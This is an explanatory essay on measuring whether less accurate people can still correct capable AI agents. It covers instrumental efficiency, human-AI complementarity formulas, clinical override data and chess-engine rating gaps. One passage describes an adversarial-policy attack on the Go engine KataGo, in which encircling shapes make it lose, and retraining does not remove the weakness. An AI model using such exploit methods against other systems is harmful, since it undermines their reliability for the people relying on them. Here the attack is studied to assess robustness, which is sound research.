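# Measuring whether people can still improve a capable AI agent's decisions

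## What it means for a person to improve an AI agent's decision

Computer programs beat the best human players at chess and Go, and AI agents (programs that choose actions in pursuit of a goal) now outperform most people at a growing number of other tasks. They still make mistakes, so researchers in fields as different as computer chess and medicine have tested whether input from a less capable person still improves an agent's decisions, makes them worse, or has no effect. Hospitals face the same question when they decide whether a doctor should confirm an AI's diagnosis, as do companies when they decide whether staff may change an order that an algorithm has placed.

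Chess is the simplest case. A grandmaster watches an engine, a program that plays chess or Go, make a move that looks wrong. The engine may have blundered, or it may have calculated something the grandmaster missed. If the rules let the grandmaster override the engine (replace its choice with another), they have to judge which is more likely before anyone knows the result.

Garry Kasparov, then the strongest chess player in the world, misjudged IBM's chess computer Deep Blue twice in two days in May 1997. In the first game of their rematch, the machine's 44th move, a rook move, puzzled him, and he attributed it to "superior intelligence", according to *Man vs Machine*, an account of the matches on his website. The move was allegedly a fail-safe for when the program could not settle on a good one. Andy Boyd of the University of Houston also recounts that Deep Blue's designers later attributed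 the move to a bug. In the second game, Kasparov resigned a position he could have drawn, just after Deep Blue had moved its king to the wrong square. His friends told him about the drawing line the next morning. The writer Nate Silver has proposed that the first misjudgment led to the defeat in the second game, though nobody can know for certain. Kasparov was the machine's opponent and could not correct its moves, but a supervisor would have had to make the same judgments about them.

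### Instrumental efficiency

Arbital, an online encyclopedia largely about AI alignment, has a term for an agent that a person cannot correct. Its article *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines an agent as instrumentally efficient, relative to a person and within a domain, if that person cannot expect to find a strategy that serves the agent's goals better than the one it chose. An efficient agent may still choose badly, as long as the person cannot tell in advance that the choice is bad and what would be better.

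Epistemic efficiency is the same property for beliefs. The person cannot predict in which direction the agent's estimates are wrong. Arbital's example is the short-run price of a heavily traded stock, which is often wrong, but hardly anyone can reliably say whether it is too high or too low.

Whether an agent is instrumentally efficient depends on the person it is compared with, the time and tools that person has, and the domain. The same program can be efficient relative to a beginner and inefficient relative to a champion, and a champion with an hour and a second engine can find moves that a champion with ten seconds cannot. An agent can be efficient at chess and bad at running a chess club. The comparison also covers only the options the agent has. A doctor who can telephone the patient's family may reach a better diagnosis than a program that has only the scan. That is a good reason to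 keep the doctor, but it does not show that the program made poor use of the scan.

The qualifier that people most easily forget is that the goals are the agent's own. When DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, professional commentators thought they saw it making mistakes, because it kept failing to build the visible lead in territory that a strong human player would want. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, pointed out that the program played for the probability of winning and gave no weight to the margin, so that a safe win by half a point was as good as a rout. A commentator who "corrected" such a move would have gained territory and lost winning chances. (AlphaGo then lost the fourth game, and Yudkowsky added a note that it was probably "superhuman with bugs", with some moves too clever for people to follow and a few that were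 simply bad.)

A person surprised by an agent's move should draw a different conclusion if the agent is efficient. Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* compares a chess engine of 1985 with one of 2015. The older engine had visible habits, such as moving its queen more often than winning required, and a moderately strong amateur could beat it. With the newer engine, "it likes to move its pawn" is no longer a useful explanation. An unaided person who expected a different move should infer that the expected move was worse than it looked, or that the engine's move was better. Kasparov made this inference about Deep Blue's rook move in 1997, when it was still premature.

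### Why being better than people is not enough

Playing strength summarizes many decisions, while instrumental efficiency has to hold for every decision where the person might step in. An engine can win every game against a grandmaster and still occasionally play a move that the grandmaster can see is inferior. It wins anyway because the grandmaster makes many more errors, and larger ones. An agent that is better than every person may therefore still be open to correction, because a less accurate person may be right in some of the cases where the agent is wrong.

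According to Arbital, an ordinary player should treat the chess programs of about 2015 as instrumentally efficient, because such a player will never recognise one of their mistakes as a mistake. Arbital does not extend this to an international grandmaster with hours to think. The article describes programs far stronger than any human player whose odd-looking moves were still not all secretly clever, and it does not dismiss out of hand the idea that a person has found a better move. Yudkowsky goes further in his essay. He treats machine chess as having been free of detectable flaws for years, and he dismisses as laughable the suggestion that even the smartest human could spot one by eye. Neither text offers data, but an experiment could settle the disagreement by measuring how often a grandmaster's preferred move beats the engine's when the two differ.

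The Go engine KataGo is a clear example of an agent that plays better than people but that people can still correct. Researchers trained an adversary program to find weaknesses in it. The adversary builds a group of stones, lets KataGo surround it, and then surrounds KataGo's surrounding stones. KataGo has many chances to save its encircled group but doesn't take them. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, using a method simple enough for a human amateur to copy. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur who copied it, said a human would find the danger "quite easy to spot", as quoted in Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*.

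KataGo's developer responded by adding such positions to the training data, but this did not fix the problem. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes a retrained adversary that still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version of KataGo, even when KataGo used a very deep search of 65,536 steps per move. The adversary won by using shapes that a human can easily handle correctly. In these positions KataGo is plainly not efficient relative to a decent amateur. It is less clear how much that amateur would help as a supervisor. The positions arise because an opponent steers towards them, and in ordinary games a person supervising KataGo would presumably have very little to correct.

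The KataGo case is also relevant to a short proof that a commenter left under the Arbital article. Suppose a person could predict the direction of some error that a superintelligence makes. A superintelligence is by definition better than people at predicting errors, including its own, so it could predict this one too and would then remove it. Hence no such error exists. The proof depends on the premise that the agent is better than people at predicting its own errors, which skill at the task does not guarantee. Although KataGo was far better at Go than Pelrine, it was worse than he was at noticing one particular way in which it goes wrong.

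### Whether the threshold matters

Another unsigned comment on the same page questions whether efficiency is an important concept. The article had argued that corporations are not superintelligences because outsiders can often see their mistakes. For example, a company's share price may jump when it abandons a policy that investors had known for years was bad. The commenter replied that very few arguments about superintelligence depend on efficiency, and that people usually have in mind systems that are smarter than humans in some ways. According to the commenter, neither the safety problem nor a system's economic value changes in kind when the system becomes smarter in every way. The commenter considers that threshold fundamental only to "how hard it is for humans to do anything useful".

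According to the reply printed beneath, efficiency is a very strong property, often stronger than a given argument needs, but the concept is still useful. Efficiency is plausible to expect given enough raw cognitive power, and market prices and game-playing programs are precedents. The concept is also a the basis for a short answer to anyone who predicts that a very capable AI will do something foolish when a person can already think of a better plan. The reply goes too far, however, in claiming that a program that isn't efficient at chess can't play superhuman chess. The article above it treats efficiency and superhuman play as separate properties, and KataGo shows that a program can be superhuman without being efficient.

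The objection seems right about safety and economic value, since an agent can do great harm or earn a great deal of money even while people can still point out its mistakes. The commenter's one exception, how hard it has become for a person to do anything useful, is what a study of human input sets out to measure. Someone deciding whether to keep a person in the loop needs to know this, and the threshold marks the point where that person's corrections stop being worthwhile.

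### From definition to measurement

A researcher can't directly observe what a person "can expect to find", but can let the person try and compare scores. The full design tests the person alone, the AI alone, and the two together on the same or comparable cases. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes two results that this design can show: augmentation, where the person with the AI does better than the person alone, and synergy, where the two together do better than either one alone.

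Other researchers say complementarity for synergy, and Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write the condition down formally. Let L stand for the total error that each arm makes on a set of cases. The team achieves complementarity when

L(team) < min{ L(person), L(AI) }.

If the AI is stronger than the person, the minimum on the right is the AI's own error, so the condition requires the team to outperform the AI working alone.

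An invented example shows why the AI-alone arm matters. Suppose that, out of 100 cases, people get 60 right on their own, the AI gets 85 right on its own, and people who see the AI's answer before making the final choice get 78 right. The people overrode the AI 12 times. They corrected two wrong answers, replaced nine right answers with wrong ones, and once replaced one wrong answer with another. A study with only the person-alone and combined arms could truthfully report that AI assistance raised performance by 18 points, from 60 to 78, but it could not show that the people's overrides had lowered the AI's score by seven points.

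Real experiments produce the same pattern. Vaccaro and colleagues describe one that tested several tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews and classifying pictures of birds, with the same interface, the same participant pool and an equally accurate AI for each. The table shows its results, in percent correct, alongside the invented ones.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Gain over person alone | Gain over the better of the two |
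|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 60 | 85 | 78 | +18 | −7 |
| Fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 | +14 | −4 |
| Bird pictures | 81 | 73 | 90 | +9 | +9 |

Augmentation was greater on the hotel reviews (14 points) than on the birds (nine). But on the hotel reviews the pair did worse than the AI alone, while on the birds it did better than either the people or the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at telling when to trust it. The bird result is encouraging for human-AI teams, but it cannot show that people improve an AI that is better than they are, because the AI was worse than the people at that task.

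Most studies cannot make this comparison because they do not measure how the AI performs alone. For their newer survey, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, gathered experiments on people working with generative AI and did not require an AI-alone arm. Of the 1,955 effect sizes they collected (each a standardised difference between two conditions), only 171, about 9%, came with a measurement of the AI working alone. There can be good reasons to measure only augmentation. Where the law or ethics rules out full automation, a hospital may only need to know whether its doctors do better with the tool than without it. That result does not show whether the doctors improve the tool's decisions.

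Testing for synergy does not fully settle whether an AI is instrumentally efficient. When a team of people and a stronger AI reliably beats that AI alone, the people are contributing something the AI's choices lack. If they worked from the same information and options as the AI, it is not efficient relative to them. A team's failure to beat the AI is weaker evidence that the AI is efficient. People may have had better ideas but failed to act on them, or the interface may have given them no sensible way to do so. An average over many participants can also hide a few whose overrides were consistently good.

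Ferrario and colleagues add some limits of complementarity as a measure. Researchers can compute it only once they know the right answers, so it can't guide a person who has to decide now, and a result may no longer hold after the AI is next updated. The measure is purely relative, so a person and an AI that both perform poorly can achieve complementarity by performing slightly less poorly together. It also doesn't account for how large the gain was or how much time and attention people spent to get it.

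### The Elo rating

Games make the three arms easier to compare, because players, engines and teams can all receive a rating on one scale. The Elo rating is a number for playing strength, and the difference between two ratings predicts the average score between the players, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. For the weaker side,

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400)),

where the gap is the stronger side's rating minus the weaker side's. With a gap of 400 points this gives 1/11, or about 0.09. Over 100 games the weaker side should collect some nine points, which might mean nine wins or eighteen draws.

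The international chess federation, FIDE, calculates expected scores from a printed table instead of the formula. *Some comments on the Rating system*, from an older edition of FIDE's handbook, describes the formula as a close approximation to the tables. In the current regulations (FIDE, 2023), a rating gap of 392 to 411 points corresponds to an expected score of 0.08. For any gap above 735 points the table gives .00, whereas the formula never quite reaches zero.

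An expected score predicts how the weaker player would do as an opponent over a whole game. A grandmaster who advises an engine has an easier job, because the engine chooses the moves and the grandmaster needs to speak up only when one is bad. A player who would lose every game to an engine might still occasionally catch a bad move, but we cannot tell how often from the rating gap alone.

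## When a less accurate person can still add something

Where every answer is simply right or wrong, researchers can measure how often a weaker party could correct a stronger one by letting the person and the AI answer the same cases separately. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, define two quantities to count:

opportunity = P(person right, AI wrong)

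risk = P(person wrong, AI right)

Opportunity is the share of cases in which the person could correct the AI, and risk is the share in which the person could replace the AI's correct answer with a wrong one. In all other cases both are right or both are wrong, so the pair's accuracy is the same whichever answer it adopts.

The oracle is an imaginary selector that picks the right answer whenever either the person or the AI has it. No real selector can do better by choosing between the two answers. The oracle gets everything right that the AI gets right, plus the opportunity cases. Counting from the person's side, it gets everything right that the person gets right, plus the risk cases:

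oracle = P(AI right) + opportunity = P(person right) + risk

So the oracle beats the AI by the opportunity and beats the person by the risk. Its gain over the better of the two is the smaller of these numbers:

gain over the better single source = min(opportunity, risk)

By the same two equations, the AI's lead in accuracy equals risk minus opportunity. So if the AI is more accurate, opportunity is smaller than risk, and opportunity limits how much the person can add.

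### When an override pays

Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and a person 75% of the time on a question with two possible answers, such as whether a bone is fractured. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the person is right 75% of the time whether or not the AI is right. Opportunity is then 0.75 × 0.10, or 7.5%, and risk is 0.25 × 0.90, or 22.5%. The oracle scores 97.5%.

Keeping the person could cut the error rate from 10% to 2.5%, but only if the right answer were chosen every time the person and the AI disagreed. They disagree in 30% of cases, and the person is right in only a quarter of those. A person who overrides the AI at every disagreement scores 75%, 15 points worse than the AI alone.

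To do better, the person needs a cue that helps to pick which disagreements to override. It might be their own confidence, a blurred image or an unusual patient. Let t be the share of opportunity cases in which the cue leads to an override, and f the share of risk cases in which it does. Then

change in accuracy = t × opportunity − f × risk

and overriding helps only if

t / f > risk / opportunity

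In the example the right-hand side is 3, so the cue has to be more than three times as common in opportunity cases, where the person is right, as in risk cases, where the AI is right. If it appears in 60% of opportunity cases and 10% of risk cases, the person gains 4.5 points and loses 2.25, which raises accuracy to 92.25%. If it appears in 25% of risk cases instead, it is still more than twice as common in opportunity cases, but the losses rise to 5.6 points and the pair ends up about one point below the AI alone.

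This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but in medicine they usually aren't. A hospital that would accept ten false alarms to catch one missed fracture may sensibly let doctors override the AI's "no fracture", even if most of those overrides are wrong. The calculation still works if each term is weighted by the benefit of the correction or the harm of the mistake.

### Correlated errors and a more accurate AI

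Independence is a generous assumption, because a case that is hard for the AI is often hard for the person too. Shi and colleagues measure the overlap by what they call excess joint error:

C = P(both wrong) − P(person wrong) × P(AI wrong)

C is zero when errors are independent and positive when the two tend to fail together. For given accuracies, it comes off opportunity and risk alike:

opportunity = P(person right) × P(AI wrong) − C

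risk = P(AI right) × P(person wrong) − C

Overlap between the person's errors and the AI's lowers the possible gain and also makes it harder to obtain, because subtracting the same amount from a small number and a large one increases the ratio between them. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between people's errors and AI models' errors on a set of tasks related to AI safety. The second row of the table uses that correlation. The last two rows raise the AI's accuracy to 99%, while the person's accuracy is 75% in every row.

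| AI accuracy | Errors | Opportunity | Risk | Oracle | Person right when the two disagree | Cue must beat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Independent | 7.5% | 22.5% | 97.5% | 25% | 3 to 1 |
| 90% | Correlation 0.41 | 2.2% | 17.2% | 92.2% | 11% | 7.9 to 1 |
| 99% | Independent | 0.75% | 24.75% | 99.75% | 2.9% | 33 to 1 |
| 99% | Person right on 22% of the AI's errors | 0.2% | 24.2% | 99.2% | 0.9% | 111 to 1 |

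The last row cannot use a correlation of 0.41. An AI that is 99% accurate makes so few errors that the correlation could not exceed 0.17, even if the person were also wrong in every one of those cases. The last row instead has the person right on 22% of the AI's errors, as in the second row.

With independent errors, the break-even ratio is the AI's odds of being right divided by the person's. If the AI is right 90% of the time and the person 75%, their odds are 9 to 1 and 3 to 1, so the ratio is 3. Raising the AI's accuracy from 90% to 99% multiplies its odds by eleven, so the cue has to be eleven times as discriminating to break even. In the last row, a person would need a cue better than 111 to 1, and a perfect cue would raise accuracy by about a fifth of a percentage point.

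This analysis assumes that the AI does not affect the person's own answer. However, people who see the AI's suggestions before they answer may repeat its mistakes. In Shi and colleagues' data, groups of raters who had these suggestions were right less often than those without them on the questions that the AI got wrong, though the study did not establish that people were randomly assigned to the conditions.

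### Where the person's contribution comes from

A person who is less accurate than the AI may still be worth consulting because they make different errors, have information the AI lacks, or know when the AI fails. These advantages overlap in practice, but progress in AI affects each one differently.

Different errors are the simplest case. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, showed noisy photographs to people and to image classifiers. On some pictures all six people were confidently right while at most one of five classifiers was, and other pictures produced the reverse. The study estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between a person and a classifier, against 0.65 to 0.75 between two classifiers. Shi and colleagues found the same order with language models: their figure of 0.41 for people and models compares with 0.60 for two models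 from different companies. A person therefore seems to bring more variety than a second AI of similar accuracy would. (The benchmark in the photograph study was a pair of people or a pair of classifiers, and a statistical model combined the answers, so it does not show that people can choose well between their own answer and an AI's.)

This advantage shrinks as the AI improves. Opportunity can never exceed the AI's error rate, so it is at most ten percentage points when the AI is 90% accurate and one point when it is 99% accurate, however unusual the person's way of thinking.

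A less accurate person can still improve an AI's decisions if they have information it lacks. In an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema, but an observer knows he has just broken his leg. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022) gives the example of a doctor who has talked with the patient, while the algorithm has only the medical record. A better algorithm with the same record would not remove the doctor's advantage, because the record doesn't include what the patient said. The advantage ends if the AI gets the same information and uses it at least as well as the doctor does. If an experiment finds that doctors improve an AI's decisions in this way, the simplest improvement may be to give the AI the doctors' notes.

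Making different errors from the AI or having extra information isn't enough if nobody can tell whose answer to use. Ferrario and colleagues similarly object that an existing account, which traces synergy to differences in information and capability, leaves out how the person and the AI compare and reconcile their answers.

A person can fill this gap by knowing when the AI fails, which corresponds to the cue in the override calculation. This takes little skill at the task itself. On a question with two possible answers, anyone who knows that the AI is wrong also knows the right answer. An amateur Go player who has read that KataGo has trouble with encircled groups has such a cue, but still needs to find a better move. This knowledge does not necessarily become less useful as the AI gets more accurate, but it has to become more precise, as the last column of the table shows. It can also go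 out of date when developers fix the flaw.

### Formal conditions for synergy

Synergy requires a person and an AI together to make fewer errors than the better of the two alone. Donahue and colleagues study when this is possible, assuming that cases fall into types and that the pair's error rate within each type lies between the person's and the AI's. Under these assumptions, synergy is impossible if one party is at least as good as the other on every type. It is also impossible if the person gives their own judgment the same weight on every type, because the pair's overall error rate is then a weighted average of the person's and the AI's overall error rates, which cannot be lower than the smaller of the two.

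If the AI has the lower average error, the pair achieves synergy exactly when

(H − A) × E[w] < Cov(w, δ_A − δ_H)

Here H and A are the average errors of the person and the AI, w is the weight on the person in a given type of case, and E[w] is its average. The terms δ_A and δ_H measure how far each party's error in that type of case is above its own average. The covariance on the right is large when the person gets more weight in the cases where the AI does unusually badly compared with the person. The left side is the error added by giving the less accurate party any weight.

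Suppose again that the AI is right 90% of the time and the person 75%, and that 5% of patients have metal implants that distort the scan. The AI is right on 33% of those patients and 93% of the others, while the person is right on 75% of both groups. The hospital lets the person decide the implant cases and the AI decide the rest. The left side is 0.15 × 0.05, or 0.0075, and the right side is 0.05 × 0.57, or 0.0285. The difference is the gain in accuracy, 2.1 percentage points, which brings the total to 92.1%. Since the person is no better at implant cases than at others, the gain comes from knowing where the AI is bad, and it disappears if the AI reaches 75% on implant cases.

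The rule that a uniformly better AI leaves no room for synergy applies only if the types of case being compared are as fine as the distinctions a person could draw. A hospital whose AI outperforms doctors in every age group and on every scanner therefore can't yet rule out synergy, because one of those groups may contain a recognizable kind of case on which the AI is worse, such as the implant patients.

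Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, drop the assumption about types and count what happens when the two sides disagree. They consider a yes-or-no question to which the person and the AI each have an answer before the pair makes a final decision. Their main conditions are:

- Agreement: if the person and the AI give the same answer, the pair adopts it.
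- Human Correction: when the pair follows the person against the AI, the person is right more often than wrong.
- Algorithmic Correction: when the pair follows the AI against the person, the AI is right more often than wrong.

If Agreement holds, synergy occurs exactly when both correction conditions hold. If the AI is also more accurate than the person, synergy occurs exactly when Human Correction holds, which means that good overrides must outnumber bad ones, as in the override calculation. If Agreement fails, each correction condition must hold by a margin large enough to cover the net loss from cases in which the pair abandons an answer that the person and the AI shared.

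These conditions are close to bookkeeping. They follow from adding up the cases and do not explain why a person's overrides are good or bad. They do tell a researcher what to count, and the paper's data on knee MRI scans show how this works. Radiologists first made their own diagnosis, then saw the answer of a simulated AI, and then made a final decision. On their own they were right 76% of the time, against 80% for the AI. Their disagreements with the AI ended as follows:

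| | Radiologist kept own answer | Radiologist switched to the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist right, AI wrong | 202 | 21 |
| Radiologist wrong, AI right | 238 | 46 |

Human Correction fails because the radiologists made 238 bad overrides and 202 good ones, and their final decisions were right only 77% of the time. Of the 1,548 decisions, 223 were opportunities, where the radiologist was right and the AI was wrong, and 284 were risks, where the AI was right and the radiologist was wrong. To match the AI, the rate at which radiologists kept their own answer had to be 1.27 times as high in opportunity cases as in risk cases. They kept it in 91% of opportunity cases and 84% of risk cases, a ratio of 1.08. A slightly better sense of when to yield would have been enough to outperform the AI. An oracle that chose the right answer whenever either the radiologist or the AI had it would have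 scored 95%.

One of the paper's baseline assumptions is that the person's errors are independent of the AI's. In the same data, the correlation between the radiologists' errors and the AI's was only about 0.04. It may be this low because the AI was simulated, and Shi and colleagues' figure of 0.41 suggests that a hospital should not count on such a low correlation.

Campagner and colleagues found synergy in three of seven clinical data sets, all ones where the clinicians were initially more accurate than the AI. They found none in the four where the AI was better. They attribute this to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but their counts support a different explanation. In all four data sets where the AI was better, clinicians kept their answer at least 84% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong. They lost accuracy mainly because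 they also kept too many wrong answers.

### What the impossibility results assume

Several papers prove that synergy is impossible or can't be guaranteed, but how much these results matter depends on their assumptions. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) proves that a pair which always adopts one of its members' answers can never achieve complementarity. Complementarity there means beating the oracle, which such a pair can't do by definition. A pair that scored 95% in the running example would beat the AI by five points and still fail this test. The theorem does show that a pair can beat the oracle only by reaching an answer that neither side started with, as when a doctor and an AI discuss a case and arrive at a third diagnosis.

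Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, claim that no rule based on the two sides' answers and confidence can produce synergy once the correlation between their errors passes a threshold. The formula for this threshold does not work for accurate systems. For an AI that is 90% accurate and a person who is 75% accurate, it gives a threshold of 2.1, but a correlation cannot exceed 1. They describe the formula as exact only when both parties are barely better than guessing.

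Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, look at a more realistic difficulty, which is that a decision-maker may not know how good an adviser is. In their basic model each side has a noisy estimate of the truth. If the decision-maker knows how the adviser's estimates relate to the truth and to their own, any information that is not redundant can improve the decision. Without that knowledge, the decision-maker can still guarantee an improvement if the adviser's estimates track the truth at least slightly and the two sides' errors are not positively correlated. With positive correlation, a guarantee requires

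γ < δ × (share of noise in the decision-maker's own estimate)

where γ is the largest overlap in errors that the decision-maker considers possible and δ is the weakest link between the adviser and the truth. (Both are covariances.)

The paper is about an AI advising a person, but the algebra also applies to a person advising an AI. The more accurate the AI, the less noise its estimate contains, and the less overlap it takes to remove the guarantee. Byun and Wilder found positively correlated errors between people and language models in data from forecasting and social science, so the easy case may be uncommon. The person's advice may still help even when there is no guarantee that it will.

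*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves the best-known result. The theorem assumes a yes-or-no question, a score that counts correct answers, and two or more calibrated agents. An agent is calibrated if the answer is yes in 60% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 60%, and likewise for every other probability. A fixed rule turns the agents' probabilities into a decision. According to the theorem, a rule that is never less accurate than the least accurate agent, whatever the cases are like, must always follow the same agent, apart from one exception for complete certainty.

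An invented example of 34 patients, built using the proof's method, shows why. The rule is to follow whichever party is more confident, meaning the one whose estimate is further from 50%.

| Patients | Truth | AI's probability of illness | Doctor's probability of illness | AI | Doctor | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ill | 60% | 20% | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| 2 | Healthy | 60% | 0% | Wrong | Right | Right |
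| 12 | Healthy | 0% | 20% | Right | Right | Right |
| 3 | Ill | 20% | 60% | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| 2 | Healthy | 0% | 60% | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 12 | Healthy | 20% | 0% | Right | Right | Right |

The AI and the doctor are both calibrated. The AI gives five patients a 60% chance of being ill, and three of them are. It gives another fifteen a 20% chance, and three of them are ill too. The doctor's figures are the same. Each gets five patients wrong, but the rule gets six wrong. When one party reports 60% and the other 20%, the patient is always ill, but neither party can tell this from their own probability. Calibration measures how reliable each party is on average, not how reliable it is when the other disagrees.

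For a real hospital, the assumption of calibration is if anything too favorable, since doctors' stated probabilities are often off. The scoring method matters more, because under squared error, averaging the two probabilities is never worse than the less accurate party. But the result depends most on the assumption that whoever picks the rule knows nothing about how the two parties' answers are related. A hospital that kept records would learn that patients with one probability of 60% and one of 20% are ill, and a rule that used this fact would get all 34 patients right. Peng and colleagues point out that successful ways of combining judgments rely either on such learning or on independent errors, and nobody can simply arrange for a doctor and an AI to err independently. So the theorem leaves synergy possible, but a hospital cannot count on it without data on both parties.

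The exception suggests a simple division of labor in which the AI decides and the person overrides it only when certain. This is always safe if the person is calibrated, because a calibrated person is never wrong when certain. High confidence is not enough. Suppose a doctor feels very sure in some cases and is right in 95% of them, while the AI is right in 99% of the same cases and their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the doctor is right only 16% of the time.

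## Rating gaps between people and game-playing engines

The chess engine Stockfish is rated about a thousand points above the best human players. Magnus Carlsen topped the world list in December 2026 with a rating of 2804, 12 points ahead of Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura (ChessBase, *FIDE ratings*, 2026). CCRL (2026), a group that plays engines against each other, rated Stockfish 17.1 at 3792 in blitz (games with a few minutes per player) in May 2026. By the Elo formula, the 988-point gap gives Carlsen an expected score of 0.0034 per game, or about one draw every 150 games. The true figure could easily be several times higher or lower.

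### Why the size of the gap is uncertain

FIDE rates people from their games against other people, while CCRL rates engines from their games against other engines. Elo predictions depend only on rating differences, so a tester could add 500 points to every engine without changing any prediction about games between engines. Pohl (2026), who publishes his own engine ratings, fixes Stockfish 19 at 3905 and calculates the others from there. He calls his unit "Celo", for computer Elo, because he thinks realistic human-scale numbers ceased to exist once engines became superhuman. Ratings can differ even within one group's lists. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 4093 at one chess variant with shuffled starting positions and 3829 at another.

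Engine testers have tried to convert one scale into the other. A formula in the forum thread *a direct comparison of FIDE and CCRL rating systems* is

FIDE rating = 0.70 × CCRL rating + 840

This adjustment lowers Stockfish 17.1's rating to 3494 and gives Carlsen more than five times as many points as the raw rating does. The rule of thumb in Laskos (2019), *CCRL scaling versus human player*, looks different but reduces to the same formula, so it adds no independent support. Laskos was answering a question about engines rated 2200 to 2700, and the formula may not hold for engines rated a thousand points higher.

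| Rating used for Stockfish | Rating | Gap to Carlsen | Carlsen's expected points per 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCRL blitz, converted to FIDE's scale | 3494 | 690 | 1.8 |
| CCRL blitz | 3792 | 988 | 0.34 |
| Pohl | 3905 | 1101 | 0.18 |

Engine ratings can be converted to human ratings by matching the scales at the low end, where people can still compete with engines, but the result depends on which engine list is used. In *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?*, Kaufman, a grandmaster who also works on engines, compared the ratings of two testing groups, CCRL and CEGT. The lists agreed near 3500 but differed by perhaps 200 to 250 points for engines about as strong as good amateurs. Aligning both lists with human ratings at the amateur level would therefore make them disagree about Stockfish's rating by the same amount. Kaufman attributed the difference to the software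 each group uses to calculate ratings.

An engine also plays better on faster hardware or with more thinking time. CCRL's blitz figure is for two minutes per game plus one second per move, scaled to an Intel desktop processor from 2013. The announcement of Stockfish 11 in 2020 included an estimate that the engine, on an ordinary four-core processor, could match the human champion with a thousandth of the champion's time, or about five seconds for a whole game if the champion had 90 minutes. Hardware also complicates comparisons between engines, because Leela Chess Zero, one of Stockfish's main rivals, runs best on a graphics card and Stockfish runs on an ordinary processor. Schröder (2026), in *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, agreed with another tester that no fair hardware configuration exists for the two.

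Draws make differences between engines look smaller. A player who wins three games for every loss is 191 Elo points ahead if there are no draws, but only 35 points ahead if 80% of games are draws. Top engines nearly always draw from the normal starting position. The engine author cosmobobak estimates a less than 1% chance that Stockfish 17 would beat itself from there. Testers therefore start from openings that favor one side, and have the engines play each opening twice with colors swapped. In Pohl's tests, White won 9,835 games, Black won 40 and 17,125 were draws. These openings make the gap between two versions visible, but it still looks modest. Stockfish 19 wins more than three times as many of these game pairs as it loses against version 18, but gains only up to 44 Elo points.

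Draws compress rating differences, which suggests that the gap between people and the best engines is larger than the rating lists imply, while the conversion formula suggests it is smaller. Serious games on even terms could settle this, but a player who expects one draw in 150 games has little reason to play them. Under either estimate, Carlsen would score fewer than two points in a hundred games.

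### Handicap games

A chess game between a person and an engine can be closer if the engine starts without one of its pieces. Chess players call these odds games. Volunteers have built versions of the engine Leela Chess Zero for odds games, and anyone can play against them on the website Lichess.

An extra knight would normally decide a game between two grandmasters. Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports a match in which Leela started each game without a knight against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman and won 14 games, drew two and lost two. Each side had 15 minutes plus ten seconds per move. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* describes three matches that Nakamura played against Leela in 2025. At blitz, he lost 14–2 with an extra knight and 9.5–4.5 with an extra rook. At bullet, which is faster, he drew a match in which Leela started without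 a queen.

In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to score more than half the points over 30 blitz games against a version of Leela that gives up its queen for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that several grandmasters and nine international masters (the title below grandmaster) failed at three minutes plus one second per move. Only Jeffery Xiong, who has a blitz rating above 2700, succeeded, by 20 points to 14. Leela's results were more than a hundred rating points better at the faster time limits used at first.

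A tournament in Jerusalem in November 2025 gave people much more time. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, published in December, compares its rook-odds games with earlier blitz games against some of the world's top 50 grandmasters. A performance rating is the rating at which a player's expected results would equal their actual results.

| | Blitz | Classical |
|---|---|---|
| Time per person | 3 minutes + 2 seconds per move | 90 minutes + 30 seconds per move |
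| Average rating of the people | 2714 | 2166 |
| Leela's wins, draws and losses | 39, 11, 9 | 18, 8, 5 |
| Leela's performance rating | 2909 | 2321 |

Leela also played at blitz speed in Jerusalem, on a home computer and in up to 12 games at once, so the drop of almost 600 points mostly reflects what the people gained from thinking longer. The drop probably overstates that gain a little, because many of the Jerusalem players were teenagers who may have been stronger than their ratings, and Leela allowed weaker opponents early draws by repetition. Against titled players, its performance rating was 2417, a drop of about 490 points.

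In a game of 60 moves, the slower time limit gives a person 24 times as long to think, which is about four and a half doublings. Each doubling therefore added over 100 rating points, so a grandmaster's FIDE rating is a poor guide to what moves they can find in a given amount of time.

The same article estimates the human rating needed to break even with Leela:

| Leela starts without | Time limit | Rating needed to break even |
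|---|---|---|
| A knight | Classical | About 2600 |
| A rook | Classical | About 2400 |
| Two knights | Classical | About 2000 |
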